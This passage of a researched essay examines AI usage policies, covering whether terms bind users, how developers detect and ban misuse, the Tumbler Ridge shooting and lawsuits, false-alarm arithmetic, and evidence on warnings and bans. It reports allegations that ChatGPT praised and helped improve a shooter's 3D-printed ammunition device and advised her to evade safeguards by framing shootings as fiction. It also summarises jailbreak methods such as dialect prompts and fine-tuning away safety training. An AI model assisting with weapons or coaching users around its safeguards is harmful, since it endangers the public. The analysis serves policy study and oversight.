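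Courts are less sympathetic to a teenager who rejects the terms but keeps using the account. In 2012 a federal court in Illinois enforced Facebook's choice-of-court clause against young users because they were still using Facebook. A teenager who keeps using a chatbot may therefore find it harder to escape its terms.

Parents who sue for their own loss have often not agreed to any terms, though a parent may have accepted them when opening an account to use parental controls. A parent's agreement also doesn't necessarily bind the child. In 2021 a federal appeals court let children sue Amazon over recordings made by its Alexa devices, although their parents had agreed to arbitration.

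People who never used the product are the hardest for a company to bind. The fourth plaintiff in the Grok class action alleges that her father used the chatbot to sexualise images of her as a minor. Any promises to xAI were made by him, not her. Courts sometimes hold outsiders to a contract, mainly when they claim benefits under it, but someone suing over a deepfake claims none. Her complaint is much like St. Clair's, and the main relevant difference is that St. Clair had accepted terms. Whether a deepfake victim can choose where to sue may thus depend on whether she had an account. A clause about Texas does not bind foreign courts either, and in March 2026 a court in Amsterdam imposed daily fines over Grok's images.

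### What the company loses, and what it keeps

The company first loses its choice of court, which can matter a great deal because many people with modest claims would give up if they had to sue far away. In October 2025 a software company suing X had to litigate in Texas because it could not show the "grave inconvenience" needed to override a valid forum clause, as reported in MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). A federal court in Illinois sent OnlyFans subscribers to England, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025).

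Arbitration clauses have a similar effect, especially when they also forbid class actions. The three disputed charges in Rose's case come to $90. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover that sum, but a class action on behalf of every subscriber in the same position could cost xAI millions. The $100 liability cap also fails if the claimant never accepted the terms, and the company cannot sue that person for breaking them. The usage policy fails as a contract too, since it relies on the same notice for the user's acceptance.

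Nobody has a general right to an account, so the company can block a request or ban a user without proving that a contract exists. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and a paying customer may be owed a refund. If a badly designed sign-up page prevents a contract from forming, the policy keeps most of its value for safety, but the company loses much of the legal protection in the surrounding contract.

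A company without a valid contract can still argue that the user was at fault, because that argument depends on what the user did and knew. But if a judge has found that a reasonable person would miss the grey link to the rules, the company will struggle to convince a jury that the user knowingly ignored them.

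## How the rules are enforced: detection, review, bans and reports to the police

A developer can ban a user with or without a valid contract, but it has to detect the breach first. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, most detection is automated, and staff can read only a small part of what the software finds.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what ChatGPT users write and their account activity. Some are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as threats or weapons. Others compute a short code, called a hash, from an uploaded image and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. The company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that several can run alongside a conversation at once, each checking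 for a different kind of harm.

Hash matching makes few mistakes, because it looks for copies of particular images. Classifiers make more, since the same sentence can be a threat, a quotation or a line from a thriller. At OpenAI, trained reviewers therefore read flagged exchanges alongside the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer study. But humans may not review every case. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older and undated page, describes rules and thresholds that trigger action automatically, while people audit the systems and decide the edge cases.

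Some users get a warning or a limit first. Outsiders cannot easily count these milder measures, partly because OpenAI counts warnings under "suspension" in its European figures, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. For a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

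New accounts are probably the weakest point in enforcement. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, yet its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, whose users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A propaganda operation that probably came from Russia returned after an earlier ban, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In October 2026 OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT, as reported in The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

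Some attackers don't need their own account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a victim's API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Banning the account behind a stolen key also cuts off the victim.

Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI then reviews the decision. For the most worrying cases, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

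Referring cases to the police is separate from answering police requests for data. Under its policy, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes the most useful totals of banned accounts. In early 2025, it reported 1.1 million for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2025). For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). The other rows of this table come from the two reports in between (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026).

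| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

It's hard to say what the eightfold jump in bans in 2026 means, because Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The total includes people banned for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, as well as people banned for breaking the usage policy.

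The success rate of appeals has also more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to admit them. The rate does not measure how many bans were wrong, because only about 3% of banned users appealed in 2026. Spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal, and some wrongly banned users probably went elsewhere instead.

The figures for child abuse material are more informative. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, so most concerned images that were already known. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported only 613 pieces of content, but hash matching was the only detection method it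 described then, so part of the rise may reflect better detection.

OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, up from 75,027 a year earlier. One user can account for several reports. The page also lists government requests to OpenAI, including 28 emergency requests. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. The page has no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or users whom OpenAI itself reported to the police.

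Google made about 1.5 million child-safety reports to NCMEC in 2023, but that total covers all its services and gives little information about its chatbot, Gemini. Google's security analysts have also published accounts of state-backed hackers using Gemini.

All three companies publish threat reports of this kind, which describe selected operations in detail. The reports help other companies look for the same attackers, but they are a poor guide to how well enforcement works overall. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. The reports also show what attackers achieved before the company stopped them. The extortionists in Anthropic's report took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, while the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI ended in June 2026 had attracted almost no attention.

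In October OpenAI closed accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America, which took away one of the operation's tools but left its staff in place. Much of the group's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

### Moderation reports, licence audits and cloud suspensions

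Large social networks have published enforcement figures for longer than AI developers, and in more detail. Meta reports how much content it removed in each category, how much of it Meta found before any user complained, and how much it restored. For some categories it also estimates prevalence, the share of all activity that breaks the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish totals but don't estimate prevalence.

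Meta's experience is also a reason to interpret large ban totals cautiously. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts, almost as many as it had monthly users, and it caught most of them within minutes of registration. Many of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans could also be of fake accounts caught soon after registration. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes, and it stopped automatically removing content for many minor violations. A similar estimate from an AI developer would be more informative to the public than the number of successful appeals.

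Software companies enforce their licences mainly by audit. Oracle's standard terms, for example, have long allowed it to audit a customer on 45 days' notice. The auditors compare what the customer has installed with what it has paid for, and Oracle bills for the difference. These audits protect revenue and have almost nothing to do with preventing harm.

Cloud companies suspend customers who break their rules, but they usually give notice. Google Cloud's standard contract has traditionally allowed customers 24 hours to correct a violation, except in emergencies. Before Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, it sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Cloud companies also try not to look at customers' data. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian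 phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. This is much less intrusive than scanning every conversation, but Microsoft depended on journalists to find the violation.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers concluded that she had broken the usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account. The company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* that staff had considered referring her to the police but decided against it. They had not found what OpenAI later called "credible and imminent planning".

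Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public and passed it to the police.

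Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

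O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to relax its threshold before the shooting. She did not mention anyone applying the new criteria to old bans. That precaution would have taken fairly little work, since OpenAI almost certainly bans far fewer people for violence than its systems flag, and it might have brought the June account back to the company's attention.

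The public wording has also become firmer. In February OpenAI still said on its website that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April it wrote that it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. O'Leary promised transparency about these reports, but OpenAI's transparency page for the first half of 2026 doesn't include a number for them.

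In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Nobody can establish whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew, or it might have persuaded them to act. The case does show how little a ban can achieve by itself. OpenAI detected the breach, reviewed it and closed the account, much as its usage policy would lead a reader to expect. The ban stopped her using one account for a while but protected no one in Tumbler Ridge.

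### The lawsuits over the shooting

The family of a badly injured girl had already sued OpenAI for negligence by the time Altman apologised. At the start of September, 30 more plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Altman, bringing the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would continue to engage in good faith (CP24, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month the province announced its own suit, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

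The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The company also argues that the shooting raises questions about Canadian policing, schools, firearms law and mental-health treatment. These are reasonable points, but a lot of money may also be at stake. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000 per person, while American juries can award far more.

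On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley let the parties withhold conversations about making weapons and explosives. The underlying motions were still pending, and no court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

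If reports about the logs are accurate, the plaintiffs can complain about ChatGPT's responses as well as about OpenAI staff's failure to make a referral. *Mother Jones* reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made on a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that the chatbot had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. Corley said a "central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

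### A ban that a reviewer lifted

An anonymous woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 over its alleged reversal of a ban on her former boyfriend. She alleges that he used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. She alleges that a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting.

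The woman says she reported him to OpenAI and the company did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he later left a mental health facility because of what she calls a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day.

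On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also told the company to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs. Keeping the account locked required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended it, but the order turned a decision the company could have reversed at any time into a legal duty for at least three weeks. Locking the account would not necessarily have stopped the man from opening another.

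If her account is right, the reviewer was wrong to disagree with the software. Developers rely on reviewers to correct false alarms, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may well come to expect them.

### Five million false alarms

A hypothetical example shows why most alarms would be false. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 5,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are planning serious violence. (The true number is unknown.) Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of those 5,000 users and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else.

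The detector then flags 4,950 dangerous users and 4,999,950 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is 4,950 divided by 5,004,900, or about one in a thousand. If dangerous users were ten times as common, the detector would still flag about 100 harmless users for every dangerous one.

Human review helps a great deal. At ten minutes a case, checking all the flags once would take more than 400 people working for a year, which a large developer could afford. Checking everyone monthly would take about 5,000. In a single round, reviewers who were also 99% accurate would still report about 4,900 dangerous users and 50,000 harmless ones to the police, or about ten mistaken reports for every correct one. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they would be judging the same text that the detector got wrong.

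The company could instead use a stricter detector, which might wrongly flag only one harmless user in 10,000 but catch only half the dangerous ones. It would produce about 50,000 false alarms before anybody reviewed them and miss 2,500 people who were planning violence.

A referral threshold involves the same trade-off. If OpenAI requires a target, a means and a date, it will send the police few useless reports, but it will miss people like Van Rootselaar. A looser test will catch more of them, but it will also lead to reports on novelists and angry teenagers. O'Leary could say confidently that the new criteria would cover the June account because she already knew what its owner had done. She did not say how many users who never hurt anyone would also meet the criteria.

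Mistaken reports can do serious harm. When OpenAI's practice of contacting the police became widely known, Futurism collected objections from readers, many of whom feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. The outlet also asked how OpenAI would stop people from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get the police to raid that person's home. To judge whether its threshold for reporting is right, OpenAI would need to know what the police found as well as how many cases it referred.

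### What enforcement costs users and researchers

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and strangers may read some of it to enforce the rules. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Two users have nevertheless brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even careful review may make people less safe if those having violent thoughts stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have steered them towards help.

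Wrongful bans do less harm to each person but affect many more people. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. Someone who uses Claude to earn a living may lose several days of work before an appeal succeeds. A company can reduce such mistakes by warning people first, but a warning also gives real offenders time to save their work and move elsewhere.

Researchers who test safeguards often have to break the usage policy. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, for example, they have to ask it to. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the risk of suspension or a lawsuit deters independent work of this kind. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules, and a technical one, which would protect such researchers' accounts from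 suspension.

They were wary of companies' existing research access programmes, because a company that selects its own testers can favour friendly ones. Much of what companies have offered since has the same weakness. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding ways round its safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for defeating the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, but only to vetted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement.

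These programmes find flaws, and a company has good reason to be careful about who probes its defences against biological weapons. But the programmes do little to help someone who wants to check the company's claims without asking it first. A researcher who wanted to know whether ChatGPT coaches people to disguise a planned shooting as fiction would have to type the kind of messages OpenAI bans people for.

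## Whether rules, warnings and bans change what people do

A usage policy could change behaviour in four ways. A person might know the rule and follow it, see a reminder when about to break it, or obey it for fear of losing an account. Failing that, the company can stop the person with a refusal, a deletion or a ban. Researchers have studied all four, but mainly on social networks, software shops and a pornography site, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots.

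### Knowing the rule

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen were testing a popular argument in law and economics, that a minority of careful readers protects all buyers because a seller with harsh terms would lose those readers' business. A well-known illustration of the argument assumes that a third of buyers are informed. In an earlier version of the study (2009), they estimated that a software seller would do better to lose every buyer who read the licence than to offer even one extra benefit, maintenance and support. An AI developer that caps its liability at $100 probably has equally little to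 fear from readers, though a bad reputation could still drive customers away.

Making the terms easier to find doesn't help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

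Older people did little better. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". The participants may have been less careful than usual because they believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. But the software shoppers, who were considering real purchases, were not careful either.

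People can know a rule without reading it. Anyone who asks an image generator to undress a child knows that this is wrong and has probably guessed that it is against the rules. Reading the policy matters more for rules that people would not guess. A programmer may not realise that training a small model on a chatbot's answers can be a breach, and a suicidal person is unlikely to expect that asking about methods is one. If such rules appear only in the usage policy, they probably have almost no direct effect on individuals.

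### Seeing the rule at the right moment

People are more likely to notice a rule if it appears where they are about to act. J. Nathan Matias tested this in 2016 with the volunteer moderators of Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports that the experiment covered 2,190 discussions over 29 days, some with a short notice of the rules at the top and some without. The moderators adjusted their software so that they could not tell which discussions had the notice, which kept them from judging comments there differently.

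Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The notice raised that by about eight percentage points, but it also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average. Suppose a discussion would have attracted 100 newcomer comments, of which moderators would have removed 48. With those average effects, it would attract 170, and moderators would remove about 66, which is a smaller share but a larger number.

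Matias could not tell whether the notice changed people's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people, because the software observed only those who commented. Besides reminding people of the rules, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, abuse and medical advice, and said there were 1,200 of them. Some newcomers may have complied because they expected someone to check.

Gentler messages have been less effective. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages, among them appeals to social norms, empathy and reputation, on 4,081 people about to use an imitation social media feed. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. A general appeal on arrival may be too vague or too early to influence what someone does a few minutes later. Most chatbot users see a link to the usage policy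 even earlier, when they sign up.

Warnings about serious crimes seem to have larger effects. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, a study published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, used a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The participants, 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter, were randomly assigned to see a warning or none. Of those who saw no warning, 60% went on to attempt access, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal. Adding an animation to that message reduced the share to 38%. That is a substantial effect for one message, although more than a third of the men still carried on. The experiment could not show whether the men who stopped looked for a similar site later.

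Pornhub has used warnings on a far larger scale. Since early 2021 it has shown a warning to people in the UK whose searches suggest an interest in child sexual abuse material. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. In March 2022 Pornhub added a chatbot that gave scripted answers and directed people to a confidential counselling service.

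Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted 4.4 million warnings on Pornhub. Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, which they interpret as a sign that many people stopped. That may be right, but a session was the activity recorded under one browser cookie. Someone who browsed privately and searched again the next day would look like two people who had each stopped after one warning. Others may have typed an ambiguous term once and never intended to repeat it. The data also begin after the warning was introduced, so nobody can compare them with what people did before.

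The evidence for the chatbot's added effect is somewhat better, because Pornhub switched it off for about a month in 2023 and left the warning in place. About 80 in every 100,000 searches triggered a warning in July 2022, when both were running, compared with about 88 in July 2023, when the chatbot was off. But Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording twice in the preceding months, and Scanlan and colleagues do not know whether people who stopped searching went to other sites or the dark web.

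Very few people took up the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 490 recorded visits to the counselling service's website and at least 68 contacts with its helpline. AI developers should probably not assume that a user who receives a crisis line number will call it, though even a few calls may justify providing the number.

### Fear of losing the account

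Warnings can also threaten a penalty. In the summer of 2020, for *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 27 Twitter users whom the company had just suspended, apparently for hateful language. They selected 4,327 of those users' followers who regularly used such language themselves, and randomly assigned each to receive either one of six public warnings or none. The warnings said that Twitter had suspended someone the follower knew and could suspend the follower too.

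In one Twitter study, a single warning reduced hateful tweets by about 10%, from roughly 7% of a person's tweets to 6.3%. This modest effect lasted a week, and the researchers found none over the longer term. The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers each. An official message from Twitter might have done more, but it might also have provoked resentment, which the researchers could not test.

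The warnings may not have worked through fear. A threat should work best when it stresses what the person stands to lose, but the two warnings that emphasised the consequences of suspension had the weakest effects, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is only a hint, because the differences between the six versions were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language. If so, their experiment belongs with the evidence on reminders. They also cite a test in which Twitter asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before posting it, and 34% of them either reviewed the reply or did not send it.

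Receiving a penalty seems to affect people for longer than a threat does. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked at Meta) and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. Facebook's software scores each comment on how likely it is to break the rule against inciting violence. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from most readers. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

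The researchers could not ethically leave violent comments up at random, so they used the deletion threshold instead of an experiment. Comments that score just above and just below it are much alike, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, deletion is probably the reason. But user reports and other systems also affect which comments Facebook deletes, so crossing the threshold only makes deletion more likely. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing it raised that chance by 50 percentage points and cut later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of one deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

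For first-time offenders, the estimate was 0.12. Users just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week, so a deletion cut violations by about half. The reduction was still there after four weeks. Deletion also led people to post between four and five fewer comments in the first week, but this effect faded. Facebook had apparently discouraged them from breaking the rule without driving them away.

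Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author. One plausible explanation is that Facebook sent a warning only when it deleted a comment, so people whose comments it hid had less reason to change. But Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, and people who write milder comments may react differently. If the missing warning explains the result, an AI developer that silently monitors its users will not change their behaviour until it tells them something. A plain refusal tells the user that the request failed, but not necessarily that it broke a rule or put the account at risk.

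The Facebook study may overstate how much people's behavior improved. It counted a violation only if Facebook hid or deleted the comment, so someone who learned to make the same threat in words the software missed would appear to have improved. Chatbot users have the same incentive to rephrase, and they find out within seconds whether the new wording worked.

### Where people go after a ban

A ban does not need to persuade anyone, but people may take the banned behaviour elsewhere. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities, many of them for hate speech. *The Great Ban* (2024) reports that affected users who stayed on Reddit became 6.6% less toxic on average. Some of the most toxic users left, however, and probably continued on other sites. Reddit became more pleasant, but the 6.6% figure covers only users who stayed, so it does not show whether people were less abusive overall.

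*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. It concludes that a ban may replace a large community on a mainstream site with a smaller but more extreme one elsewhere. It also argues for acting early, because a ban slows a community's growth and an earlier ban leaves fewer members to move.

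Chatbot users can probably move elsewhere after a ban more easily than Reddit communities can. A community that moves loses readers, newcomers and some of its members, whereas a fraudster who wants a convincing email or a teenager asking about self-harm needs no audience and can open another chatbot in a minute. Acting early still helps because it leaves less time for harm on the first account, but there is no community for a ban to stop from growing.

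The main obstacle to switching models is the quality of the alternatives. Someone who needs only a few paragraphs of propaganda will lose very little by using a weaker open-weight model, but a person who needs the most capable model available to break into a well-defended network may lose a lot. Bans and refusals therefore probably do the most good where the harmful task is hard and few developers have a model that can do it, and the least where any chatbot would be good enough.

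### Evidence from AI products

No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI developer's usage policy changes what its users do. Researchers could test this by showing a rule to a randomly chosen group of chatbot users and comparing their requests with those of users who didn't see it. The existing evidence covers how often people and products break the rules, and what some offenders did after a company stopped them.

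OpenAI lets customers publish custom versions of ChatGPT in its online store, provided the chatbots follow its rules. When the store opened in January 2024, those rules banned chatbots devoted to romantic companionship. Within days, the news site Quartz found several "girlfriend" chatbots there. The people who made them either had not read the rule or did not expect OpenAI to enforce it.

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) is a more systematic audit of 782 custom chatbots from the store, covering romance, cybersecurity and academic work. The researchers' software sent each chatbot requests designed to draw out forbidden behaviour, and a language model judged the replies. About 59% of the chatbots showed signs of breaking OpenAI's usage policy. Popular chatbots were no more compliant than obscure ones, which suggests that they were not supervised more closely.

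The 59% violation rate doesn't apply to the whole store, because the researchers chose categories where violations were likely. It also doesn't show that the policy had no effect, because there was no similar store without a policy to compare. Most of the violations came from OpenAI's underlying model, not from the changes people had made to it. OpenAI was holding its customers to a standard that its own model did not meet, so a customer who had read the policy carefully could still have published a chatbot that broke it.

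Refusals stop some requests, but users can often get round them. Klyman cites studies in which researchers got models to break their developers' rules by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. In other work, researchers removed much of a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service. Klyman concludes that even developers who keep their models on their own servers probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. These studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since added safeguards. The researchers were also experts trying to defeat the models' protections, and a refusal may be enough to stop a casual user.

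Determined people come back after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge killer and a probably Russian propaganda operation did. People can also turn to other tools when a chatbot refuses to help. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

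OpenAI knew about the rest of that campaign only because the user came back. A developer usually can't see what people do after they move to a competitor or run a model on their own computer, and it doesn't recognize returning users who disguise themselves well. Reports of returning offenders therefore show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. They also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, which would be the policy's main success.

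### Companies and individuals

Klyman argues that usage policies may restrain cautious companies but do little to change what individuals do, but did not measure either effect. The readership studies support the claim about individuals, since a document that almost nobody opens cannot do much. But the experiments on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook show that people do respond when they see a rule at the right moment or when breaking it has a visible consequence. The claim is therefore probably right about published policies, but too pessimistic about what a company could achieve by showing users the same rule on screen.

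There is less evidence about companies, and most of it is indirect. Klyman suggests that some developers release models without use restrictions because customers' lawyers might otherwise recommend a competitor's model. If so, those customers read the terms and act on them. OpenAI's reported deletion of its ban on military uses is similar evidence, since the company would have had little reason to delete the ban if armed forces and their suppliers had been willing to ignore it.

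Both examples also show that a business can avoid a rule it dislikes by choosing a different model or, if it is a valuable enough customer, by negotiating an exception. Neither necessarily reduces the forbidden activity. A weapons manufacturer that reads a ban on weapons work and picks an unrestricted open-weight model instead complies with the first developer's policy but can still do the same work.

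A company's caution also depends on what it could lose. A bank has assets and a reputation to protect, answers to regulators, and employs someone to check contracts. A person who publishes a girlfriend chatbot from home may count as a business customer but has almost nothing to lose except an account. Even large institutions break the rules when they think no one will notice. One example is the Israeli military unit that lost some of its Microsoft services in 2025 despite having plenty of lawyers.

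Even at a large company, lawyers may study the usage policy closely before signing the contract, but employees type the requests, and most of them have probably never opened the document. The company can address this by training its employees, restricting what they use the model for and disciplining them. A developer that wants its policy to influence how business customers use the model could require such measures, much as Anthropic requires precautions for machinery that Claude controls.

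## What the contract achieves when the developer cannot control use

A developer can require business customers to train their staff or fit an emergency stop, but unless it can check, it has to trust them to comply. If the model is running on a stranger's laptop or the customer is an army, the developer may be unable to check, or to do much about what it finds. It then has little to rely on except the contract and the courts.

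### How a licence is meant to follow the model

Open-weight developers use licences whose restrictions are supposed to pass from one user to the next. Researchers who wanted to share models widely, but not for every purpose, drafted a family of such licences called Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. The best-known one came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Among other things, it forbids using the model to exploit minors or give medical advice.

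Suppose a start-up downloads Stable Diffusion, adapts it for fashion photography and publishes the result. The licence obliges the start-up to include the same restrictions in its own terms and to tell its users about them. A photographer who downloads the adapted model takes on the same obligations, including the duty to pass them on. Meta uses a simpler method: anyone who passes on Llama, or a model built from it, must include a copy of Meta's licence, which requires users to follow the usage policy.

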